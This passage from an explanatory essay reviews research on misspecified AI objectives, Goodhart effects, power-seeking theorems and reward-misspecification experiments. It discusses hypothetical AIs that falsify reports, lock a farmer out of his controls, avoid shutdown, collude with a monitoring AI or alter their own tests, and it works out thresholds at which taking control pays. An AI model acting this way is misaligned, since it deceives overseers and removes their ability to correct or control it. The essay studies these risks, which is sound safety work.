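| 400 | 40 | 28.3 | 10 | 0 |

Under the sum, the flawed AI with a budget of 400 delivers 28.3, more than a perfectly aligned AI could deliver with 100. Regret doubles from 5.9 to 11.7, yet people are much better off with the more powerful AI. They have no diversity or well-being, but so much revenue and engagement that the total is higher. This is possible because the sum treats goods as substitutes, so enough of one makes up for the loss of another.

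If welfare depends only on whichever good is scarcest, no budget is large enough to help. No amount of food, for example, makes up for having no air. (This rule falls just outside the model, which requires G to rise with every good, but more food adds nothing while air is the shortage.) Whether more resources make a flawed AI better or worse for people can therefore depend on how well the things it pursues can replace the things it ignores, even when the AI does the same thing in both cases.

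### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the recommender example is limited because the omitted goods can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For a given level of welfare u, the theorem requires that all feasible states with welfare of at least u lie within some finite region, so a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. When this holds for every u, optimizing any proxy that leaves out a good will eventually bring welfare down to u or below, provided the omitted good can fall low enough.

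The proof extends the argument about freed resources. Among the feasible states with welfare of at least u, one has the highest M. From that state, the AI can still raise M by lowering an uncounted good and using the freed resources to increase a counted one, unless the floor prevents this. The highest values of M therefore lie outside this set of states, and an AI that keeps raising M must eventually leave it. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, some proxy exists that an AI can push as high as possible while welfare keeps returning to u or higher.

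A hypothetical example helps show the role of the floor. The amounts of two goods can total at most 10, and an amount s of either is worth 1 − 1/2^s. Each extra unit of a good is worth half as much as the one before, and each unit below zero does twice as much harm as the one before. The best plan is 5 of each, worth 1.94. The AI counts only the first good.

| Floor of the second good | Where the AI stops | True goal G |
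|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 1.0 |
| −5 | (15, −5) | −30 |
| −10 | (20, −10) | −1,022 |

If each unit of either good were always worth 1, the AI would stop in the same places, with the second good at its floor, but G would be 10 every time and people would lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss is unlimited if each extra unit of a good adds less value, relative to the resources it takes, the more of that good there is, and if some technical conditions hold. Economists commonly assume such diminishing returns, and the assumption is plausible for most of what people want.

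The paper's recommender example does not meet the theorem's conditions, although the paper says it does. The theorem assumes that lowering a good always frees resources. In the example, the budget counts the square of each quantity, so −3 uses as much of it as 3 does. The AI therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and G never falls under 14.1, however low the floor is. The example shows that optimization can go too far, but it does not support the claim about unlimited loss.

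An AI's reach matters most for its effect on the floors. An AI that only ranks posts can make a site unpleasant, but users can leave, which limits how miserable it can make them. If it also handles their private messages, news and payments, it can do them much more harm. This wider authority both adds resources and lowers the floor, and these changes have quite different effects. In the small example, raising the budget from 10 to 20 with the floor at zero leaves G at about 1. Lowering the floor by 10 instead causes a loss of more than a thousand.

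### Objectives that aim for an ordinary amount

The theorems assume that the AI's objective always rewards more of what it counts. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's warning, points out that the argument is less obvious for an AI whose target is an ordinary value rather than a maximum. An AI told to make as many widgets as possible gains by dominating the industry and then taking over the world. But if it is told to make 15, and efficient ordinary production yields that many, it seems to have no reason to disturb anything else.

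The same essay goes on to explain why this may not be enough. Suppose the AI's objective is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Its expected score is

−variance of w − (average of w − 15)²

Efficient production brings the second term to zero, but supplies and machines fail at random, so w still varies. The AI can then improve its score only by making output more predictable. It might build excess capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could interfere, all to produce an ordinary number of widgets with extremely low variance.

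The danger here is much easier to contain than with an AI that maximizes the number of widgets. If output varies with a standard deviation of 2, perfect control of the world raises the score by only 4, and an AI that has cut the standard deviation to 0.1 has just 0.01 left to gain. A modest penalty for using resources would then outweigh the gain from further control. Without such a penalty, an AI that maximizes only this score would still pursue the last 0.01.

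Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also assumes that every good competes with every other, so the AI can never get more of one by protecting another. This can fail on a real social network, where users who find the content monotonous may leave, reducing advertising revenue. A revenue-seeking AI would then keep the content fairly diverse without being told to. But it would do so only to the extent that this brought in money, and users who have nowhere else to go will stay even if the content is monotonous.

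### How much a designer would have to specify

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people can't list every good, although in the recommender example, adding the two missing goods would complete the list and solve the problem. Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. The lower bound introduced with the farm example addresses this question.

Consequentialist objectives score an AI by the outcomes it produces, regardless of how it produced them. The alternative is to judge its actions directly, as developers do when they train an AI to imitate what people did. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it also leaves the AI free to use methods nobody would have approved.

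In their model, the true goal gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer sends the AI a message of limited length, which is the proxy's only information about the true goal. The AI then learns exactly which outcomes follow from each course of action and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy score.

The threshold for catastrophe, t, lies between the outcome an AI produces when it knows nothing and the outcome it produces when it skillfully pursues the wrong objective. Marklund and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with a humanoid robot. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. If the coding agent that maintains an electricity grid knew nothing, it would leave the grid as its human managers run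 it.

Attainability, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, is an average over the environments the agent might face. As before, p is its value for the most attainable outcome. Let b be the value of skillfully maximizing an arbitrary objective. (In the general theorem, b also includes half a standard deviation as an allowance for variation.) Written out in full, the lower bound is

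(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The simplest case shows where the multiplication comes from. Every outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0, and only one in a hundred is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which group that is. The AI finds out, then chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For the result to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designer must supply an average of 2.33 bits for each of the million groups.

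Fixing individual faults may therefore not be enough. Marklund and colleagues accept that once someone notices a bad outcome, such as the grid agent altering its own tests, designers can usually change the objective to rule it out. But the AI will then choose the next-highest-scoring outcome, and there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so designers who relied entirely on human comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. That is a lot of work but not impossible, and an AI trained on much of what people have written has already received information about their preferences in another way. The bound rises surprisingly little as safe outcomes become rarer. If only one outcome in 10¹⁰⁰ were safe, the bracket would be 165 and the requirement would be about 20 megabytes.

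### What counts as power in this result

The bound depends far more on attainability than on how rare safe outcomes are. The following figures use t = 0.5 and b = 0.01.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits |
| One in ten | 23 bits |
| Certain | 2.3 bits |

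So the bound falls as the AI becomes better able to bring about any outcome, which seems to contradict the idea that power is the danger. The bound falls because a designer who can rely on the AI to achieve any outcome needs to describe only one good one. If nearly everything the designer describes is impossible, the AI needs instructions about a huge number of alternatives.

A low bound doesn't mean a particular AI is safe. The theorem concerns the best proxy a designer could write with a given amount of information, whereas an AI already at work has whatever proxy its training produced. More reach can make such an AI safer or less safe, depending on where the proxy's mistakes are. Two invented proxies illustrate this in the simple case where one outcome in a hundred is safe. Proxy A ranks a safe outcome first and everything else in random order. Proxy B ranks a disastrous outcome first,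 followed by a very long list of safe ones. The table gives the chance of a safe result.

| Chance that any given outcome is attainable | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 0.999999 |
| One in ten | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| One in two | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Certain | 1 | 0 |

An AI with proxy B behaves like the AIs in the warnings about power, because it does well until it can reach the outcome B ranks highest. An AI with proxy A does badly until it can do the one thing A's designer got right. An AI trained only on modest outcomes probably resembles the one with B more, because its designers corrected the mistakes they saw and could not see those the AI had no means of acting on. This is an argument about how people make proxies, and the theorem does not establish it.

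The theorem shows that capability, in the form of knowledge, is dangerous. The ignorant agent and the capable one have the same courses of action, but only the capable one knows what each will lead to. In the hospital example, the city would give the AI control of admissions on the first day and change nothing afterward, while the AI gradually learned what that control made possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this learning leads to catastrophe if the objective contains too little information. Their proof doesn't cover what happens when the city adds permissions.

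Extra permissions could change the bound in either direction. They make some outcomes easier to attain, which lowers it, but they can also make more bad outcomes possible, which reduces b and raises it. If the AI can do so little that maximizing an arbitrary objective still yields 0.4, the bracket is only 0.03, and with an attainability of one in a million the bound is about 29,000 bits. With wide authority, b at 0.01 and the same attainability, the bound is about 80 times as high. But if that authority also made outcomes a hundred times easier to attain, the bound would be slightly below the original 29,000 bits. Support for the claim that authority itself is dangerous has to come from elsewhere, such as the falling floors in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model or the proxy that is accurate only over a narrow range.

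### Whether outcomes are really unrelated

The theorem assumes that different outcomes, or clusters of outcomes, have independent values. This does not fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a single piece of information, such as "diversity matters too", improves the ranking of every state at once. If human preferences have a similar structure, one short message can replace millions of separate ones.

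The theorem also assumes that how good an outcome is has no connection to how attainable it is. But people have long made good outcomes easier to attain by building hospitals and electricity grids and training staff to run them. A designer for the grid knows that at least one acceptable outcome, in which the grid keeps working much as it does now, is easy to bring about.

Because p refers to the most attainable outcome or cluster, the bound falls to a few bits if there is even one cluster that the AI can nearly always reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that clusters help less than one might expect, because a whole cluster is no more attainable than a single member if similar outcomes are equally attainable and each course of action has one definite result. These conditions seem too strict for the grid. An outcome in their example is a complete history of the requests, data and logs that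 the agent will see. The agent has almost no chance of bringing about one particular history, since it doesn't write the requests, but it may have an excellent chance of bringing about some history without a blackout.

It is still hard to write an objective that is both safe and useful. An AI that leaves the grid unchanged would avoid catastrophe but be useless. The designer wants improvements that nobody has thought of yet, and there may be no familiar cluster to point to for those. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens with an AI that stops learning before people start using it, as most current systems do, because it may not be explicitly optimizing any objective by then.

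### Goldilocks' Law

Goldilocks' Law promises that some proxy, moderately optimized, beats ignorance. Marklund and colleagues model moderation by having the AI choose a mixture of policies, P, that maximizes

λ × expected proxy score − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ mixes the best ignorant policies equally and λ is the optimization pressure. This is the same trade that developers make when they train a language model with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With λ at zero, the AI acts in ignorance. As λ rises, it gives more weight to policies with high proxy scores.

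The proof uses a proxy equal to the true goal multiplied by a small positive constant, plus random noise. When λ first rises above zero, the noise favors good and bad policies equally, so its effect averages out. The scaled goal still favors better policies, so average true value rises at a rate equal to the constant times the variance in true value among the ignorant policies. This rate is positive unless all those policies are equally good.

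The initial gain can also be tiny. If the copy has a strength of 0.01 and the policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the gain is 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.0004 for each unit of λ. The law would hold even if the improvement were too small to notice. It also applies only to a proxy whose errors are pure noise. If a proxy overrates the worst policies, even the first step of optimization could reduce true value.

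This proof also shows how harmless-looking noise can lead to catastrophe at high λ. At worst, selecting on noise alone gives an average outcome. In this model, an average outcome is terrible because most possible arrangements of the world are worthless to people. The ignorant agent does much better than average because it lacks the skill to bring about most of those arrangements.

### Whether one level of power is dangerous for every wrong goal

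A stronger hypothesis is that virtually any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, they take no position on whether it is true and ask what it would take to find out.

Kovarik and colleagues examine an argument that begins with the difficulty of specifying goals. People can't define happiness, or even being alive, exactly enough to capture what they mean. An AI with a slightly wrong goal can usually achieve more of it by taking apart things people need to survive and using them as resources. The AI may also expect people to object and act against them first. Restrictions will not contain a sufficiently powerful agent. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade a person to act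 for it, build a helper that is under no such order, or rub out the chalk.

The middle of this argument closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, with human survival as the good that the objective leaves out. But Kovarik and colleagues set conditions that a model must meet before it can be used to test the whole argument, and the recommender model fails several. Ideas such as well-being must not be basic ingredients of the model, because that removes the difficulty of defining them, yet the recommender example represents well-being as a number. The model must also give the AI at least one way around restrictions, such as people it could work through, copies it could make of itself or limits it could tamper with, and the example includes none of these.

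Each condition makes a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them could be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. If so, the lack of a proof that AI could cause extinction is not good evidence that it couldn't. By the same reasoning, theorems about four goods or a million unrelated outcomes cannot establish that AI would cause extinction.

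The weak version also leaves out how much power is dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues contrast it with a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization causes harm and how that depends on the goal. Without such an estimate, it is easy to confuse two claims:

- For every wrong goal, there is some level of power at which pursuing it is catastrophic.
- There is some level of power at which pursuing any wrong goal is catastrophic.

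A set of imaginary farms shows the difference. The AI's objective is still M(x) = x on every farm, but the harvest is worth x − cx², with a different c for each. The smaller c is, the more accurate the objective. An AI that opens the valve fully does worse than leaving the field dry once the valve is larger than 1/c. That threshold is 20 centimeters on the original farm, 200 where c is a tenth as large, and 2,000 where c is a hundredth as large. Every farm has a dangerous valve size, but it depends on c, so if c can be arbitrarily small, no single size is dangerous on all of them.

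Even the first claim can fail. Suppose the AI on the original farm has the objective x − x²/25, which is still wrong but accounts for some of the damage from overwatering. It will choose 12.5 centimeters no matter how large the valve becomes, and the harvest will be worth about $4,700 instead of the best possible $5,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on unlimited loss has the form of the first claim, since how low the floor must be depends on the proxy. Marklund and colleagues come closer to the second, because in their model a single level of capability brings average performance below the threshold for every proxy that contains too little information. But that level is complete knowledge of the environment, and their theorem does not identify any lower level at which average performance falls below the threshold.

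People deciding how much authority to grant an AI need to know which claim is true. If the first claim is true, improving the objective can make it safe to grant more power. On the imaginary farms, cutting the error to a tenth allows a valve ten times as large. If the second claim were true, then beyond a certain level of power an improved objective would be no safer than a crude one unless it were exactly right. A person can also accept the first claim and still think that AI poses no danger of extinction, because AI may never reach the level of power required.

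## When cooperating with people stops being the best plan

An AI can have reason to stop cooperating long before it is powerful enough to threaten anyone's survival. Suppose the hospital AI wants the city's whole health budget to go to intensive care. While it is only a scheduler, it asks the hospital board for the money and gets about 30% of what it asks for. It could falsify the bed figures to get the rest, but the ward doctors would probably notice and the board would replace it. Once the AI hires the doctors and writes the reports the board reads, falsifying the figures is much more likely to work.

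### The cooperation threshold

Let cooperation give the agent a share s of what it wants, for certain. An attempt to take control gives it everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. Write u for the agent's utility, scaled so that having nothing is worth 0 and having everything is worth 1. The attempt then has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p, so the agent prefers it when

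p > u(s)

If the agent values resources linearly, it tries to take control once p exceeds its share, s. With the same objective and s fixed at 0.3, the hospital AI cooperates when p is 0.1 and tries to take control when p is 0.5.

Many agents value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. If utility is the fourth root of resources, a 30% share is worth 0.3^(1/4), or about 0.74, and the AI still cooperates when p is 0.5. The table gives the threshold for several shares.

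| Share from cooperating | Linear utility | Square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

An agent with fourth-root utility and 1% of what it wants is slightly harder to tempt than a linear agent with 30%.

Authority can raise s as well as p, so more power doesn't always bring an agent closer to its threshold. If the board had come to trust the hospital AI and granted 60% of its requests, even the linear version would have cooperated at p = 0.5. The danger comes when an agent's chance of overriding people grows faster than what it gets by working with them. That chance can also rise without the agent becoming more capable. Carlsmith points out, for example, that an AI assigned to monitor the agent could collude with it.

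### Agents that are easily satisfied

Economists call an agent risk-averse if it prefers a sure share to a gamble that yields the same share on average, as the agent with fourth-root utility does. Shulman argued in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that almost any set of goals leads to some risk aversion over resources. An AI would then accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought it was very likely to win a conflict.

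Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops this into a proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse and then pay them to cooperate. In one example, an AI gets utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) from w dollars, has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It will cooperate for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI with the same chance of success whose utility was linear in money would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

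Trust limits what any payment can achieve. If people keep their promise with probability q, the threshold falls to q × u(s), which can't exceed q. Suppose Forethought's AI is 99% sure of being paid. Its price is then $70 when its chance of taking over is 50%, $240 at 90% and $460 at 98%. At 99%, no sum is enough. Because a small payment secures its cooperation at nearly every level of power below that point, a long record of easy cooperation gives little warning of the change. Forethought accepts that the scheme fails for AIs that are nearly certain of success, and hopes that weaker ones can first be paid to help with alignment.

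Wanting very little can also cause problems at low levels of power. With the utility function above, the AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. An AI eight times as risk-averse would steal the $10. In an old example that Carlsmith cites, an agent that wants only one paperclip takes over the world to be more certain of having it. As with the AI that wanted exactly 15 widgets, the gain is tiny, but it is reason enough to take over if doing so has no downside for the agent.

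### Why most goals give a reason to gain power

The threshold exists only if control would get the agent more of what it wants. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, it would for most goals, because resources, survival and freedom from interference help achieve almost any of them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the thesis for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. It defines the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent either stay put or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

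The main theorems rest on a counting argument, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can either die at once or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two and a fruit is best in the other four, so most assignments favor survival even though none gives survival any value of its own. More generally, suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of the set another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the first action as favor the second. Shutdown is usually a single dead end, so most reward functions favor avoiding it.

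Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent acts optimally, which real AIs don't. Turner and Tadepalli replaced this with a weaker condition. Suppose that for every setting of an agent's goals that makes it choose from the smaller set of outcomes, there are n rearrangements of that setting that make it choose from the larger one, with no overlap between them. Then the settings that favor the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to 1. The condition fails for an agent that picks the same outcome whatever its settings. Developers want AIs they can direct toward many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that this flexibility produces the tendency to choose from the larger set.

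Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a trained agent pursues its own values, not rearrangements of them. If it values death most, it will choose death, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would lead it to choose fruit. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor entering it, and so that developers could make AIs safe just by giving them access to it. Replying that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same means giving up on counting states to predict what agents will do.

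This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. The theorems still show that an AI can be averse to shutdown without having a survival instinct, and that developers who want an AI to accept shutdown have to give it values that favor accepting it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random. They also don't establish when an agent that seeks power, as they define it, would take it from others.

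### Why the prediction is stronger near absolute power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) avoids counting states and makes fewer assumptions about goals. Tarsney describes a position by all the lotteries, or sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes, that an agent could bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first.

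Real choices are rarely so clear, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, it can either rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each.

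| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Someone who doesn't know which kind they face can't say which option gives the agent more useful power.

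The disagreement disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would let either agent get a value of 1, the most it could get from any position, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis may predict little about AIs in a world of many competing powers, but more about AIs with a good chance of near-total control.

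So as an AI's reach grows, its particular goals may matter less to whether it wants control. With little reach, the hospital AI might prefer a say over staffing or over equipment, depending on what it values. If it could run the entire city, it could more easily achieve almost any goal that depends on how the city runs. Its earlier lack of interest in some power would then be a poor guide to whether it would want control of the city. Tarsney's result is about the appeal of having absolute power, though, and an agent must still decide whether to risk trying for it. The agent might already expect to do very well without it, or expect to lose too much by trying. Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs are anything like random.

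### What else has to be true of the AI

Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk, including some of his own earlier work, have used instrumental convergence too loosely. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he sets out what must be true before an AI would seek power in a worrying way.

Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, act on them, and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider plans for gaining power. Other conditions concern its motives. It must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Finally, seeking power must be better, by the AI's own values, than its best alternative. Carlsmith expects AIs to meet the first two sets of conditions, or come close, but he is much less sure about the last one.

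He breaks this last condition into four parts. One way to write them as a formula is to let S be the value to the AI of its best cooperative option, A the value of the power it could gain, I its dislike of what it must do to gain it, and F its dislike of failing. It will then try to take power when

p > (S + F) / (A − I + F)

With S at 0.3, A at 1, and F and I at zero, the threshold is 0.3, as before. Setting F to 0.5 raises it to 0.53, and setting I to 0.5 as well raises it to 0.8. Fear of failure matters less as p approaches 1, and not at all once success is certain, but if I is above 0.7, cooperating remains the best plan even then.

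Thorstad makes a similar point with the example of a bank robbery. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. There is a large gap between finding power useful and pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality well enough to make extreme misreadings of their instructions unlikely. That helps with misunderstandings, but an AI can understand a moral rule and give it little weight.

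An AI's goals might also be too short-term for power to be useful. Carlsmith's example is a coding task due in ten minutes, which leaves no time to break into other computers for extra computing power. Many useful tasks are short, so this objection may apply to a lot of AI work. It is weaker for an AI that runs a company or manages a pension for years. Developers might also create long-term goals by accident, for example if an AI took "harmlessness" to include preventing harm in the distant future.

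Other goals concern the agent's own conduct, such as not lying or not hacking. An AI with such goals may pass up a useful power if getting it would mean breaking one of these rules. But Carlsmith points out that an AI with many easy ways to take over might find one that broke none of its rules, so greater power can lower I as well as raise p. He also thinks a good list of rules could block most of these routes, particularly if it included a rule against doing anything people would disapprove of at the time.

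Respect for consent is especially promising because it applies to any method the AI might use. People would refuse nearly every plan to override them, so an AI that cared enough about their refusal would have no acceptable way to override them. But the AI would have learned what consent means from ordinary cases. If it chose what the hospital board read and who sat on it, it might obtain votes that fit its idea of consent but that nobody would call free. Its rule about consent would then be another proxy that fails as the AI gains power.

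### How this differs from extremal Goodhart

The farm's first AI flooded the fields because its objective overrated water. An AI that overrides people may not do anything so extreme. Suppose the valve can deliver up to 20 centimeters of water, but the farmer limits it to 8 as a precaution, which yields a harvest worth $4,800. The AI could try to lock him out of the controls. If the attempt fails, he will unplug the AI and the fields will get no water. The table compares three objectives for the AI, with values in thousands of dollars.

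| AI's objective | Depth the AI prefers | Chance of success above which it locks him out | Harvest if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| x − x²/25 | 12.5 | 0.87 | 4.69 |
| x − x²/20, the exact value of the harvest | 10 | 0.96 | 5 |

Improving the objective raises the threshold for a takeover and makes a successful one less damaging to the crop. But even the AI that values the harvest exactly right will lock the farmer out if it is at least 97% sure of success. The fields would get an ordinary amount of water and the harvest would be worth $200 more. The farmer, however, could no longer change the depth if he learned something the AI didn't know or wanted something else.

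An objective that included the farmer's control of his own farm, at any value above $200, would remove this incentive. If keeping control is worth $1,000 to him, the third AI's objective is exactly right about water but overvalues by $1,000 every plan that locks him out. Better measurements of the crop would not reveal that error.

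## Experiments that raise optimization power and keep the objective fixed

Experiments can partly answer whether more power makes an AI with a flawed objective do worse. They require a true goal that researchers can measure. Researchers usually write down a true goal and a proxy, train AIs on the proxy alone, making some more powerful than others, and score them all on the true goal.

### Traffic, epidemics, insulin and a video game

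Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained AIs by trial and error in four simulated settings: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these settings and trained networks of many sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

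| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true goal fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
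| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Performance on the true goal fell in five of nine cases. In four of those, the AI began to behave differently once its network passed a certain size, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

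In the clearest of these cases, the AI's objective is average speed. Cars from a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the AI controls some of them. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learn to stop their cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway, which far outnumber them, no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises. But the people in the stopped cars never arrive, so the average commute gets much longer.

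To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 cars, one of them on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 travel at 25 meters per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 28, which raises the average over all 20 to 26.6. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as every car keeps moving, and a small network always keeps them moving.

Greater capability helped in one of the Riverraid cases. The proxy rewarded the AI for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less, but they steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The flaw did no harm because surviving happened to raise the score in that game. It might have done harm in a slightly different game, since some of the AIs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of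 the level, which let them survive without playing.

Two of the five failures look less like failures when described in full. The larger epidemic networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse only because the true goal included the political unpopularity of restricting people who could see little sign of disease. The larger diabetes networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored them by expense, as a patient short of money might, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. A patient who cared only about health would have preferred the larger networks. Both cases fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of goods that an objective leaves out, but neither AI did anything most people would call dangerous.

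In most cases, the proxy correlated strongly and positively with the true goal across an AI's own runs, even late in training, so the proxies were not obviously bad. The only negative correlation was in the highway case that rewarded average speed.

### Finer control over a car

Pan and colleagues also varied power in three other ways, using one proxy for each. In Riverraid, the true goal at first rose along with the proxy, but fell with longer training. That proxy, which penalizes jerky movement too little, had done no harm as networks grew, so a proxy can be safe under one kind of added power and unsafe under another. In the epidemic, more testing gave the AI better information, and the true goal fell slightly.

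The remaining variable, the fineness of the AI's actions, comes closest to widening the AI's options. Larger networks and longer training improve an AI's search, and better observations give it more information about the world, but finer actions let it do things it could not do before. In the traffic setting, the AI chooses how hard to accelerate, and the simulator rounds its choice to the nearest multiple of some step. Halving the step keeps every existing action and adds a new one between each neighboring pair. With the size of the network fixed, finer steps lowered performance on the true goal and left the proxy score roughly constant.

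The proxy score did not rise, which is odd. Perhaps many driving styles earned almost the same score and differed mainly in how good they were for the people in the cars, so the extra actions let the AI settle on a worse style without lowering its score. The recommender AI in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example similarly gave up the last of users' well-being for a tiny gain in its score.

This is still a modest test of reach, because a more precise pedal only gives finer control over the same car, whereas the hospital AI that gains control of admissions can affect patients in a way it couldn't before.

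### Curves for a learned proxy

Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies as formulas, but the proxy for a language model is often a learned reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model optimizes such a proxy harder. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of humans. They used the gold model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on these judgments, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

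They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the language model's ordinary ones by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The gold reward followed these curves:

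best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they erode. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these values.

| Answers to choose from (approximate) | d | Gold reward, in standard deviations |
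|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Picking from 147 answers is best, and picking from 22,000 does no better than picking from six.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β. If β falls by a fifth in the example, to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5 and the gold reward there rises by a quarter, to 1.25. The best number of answers rises to about 1,400, so a moderately better proxy allows a search through nearly ten times as many answers before the gold reward starts to fall.

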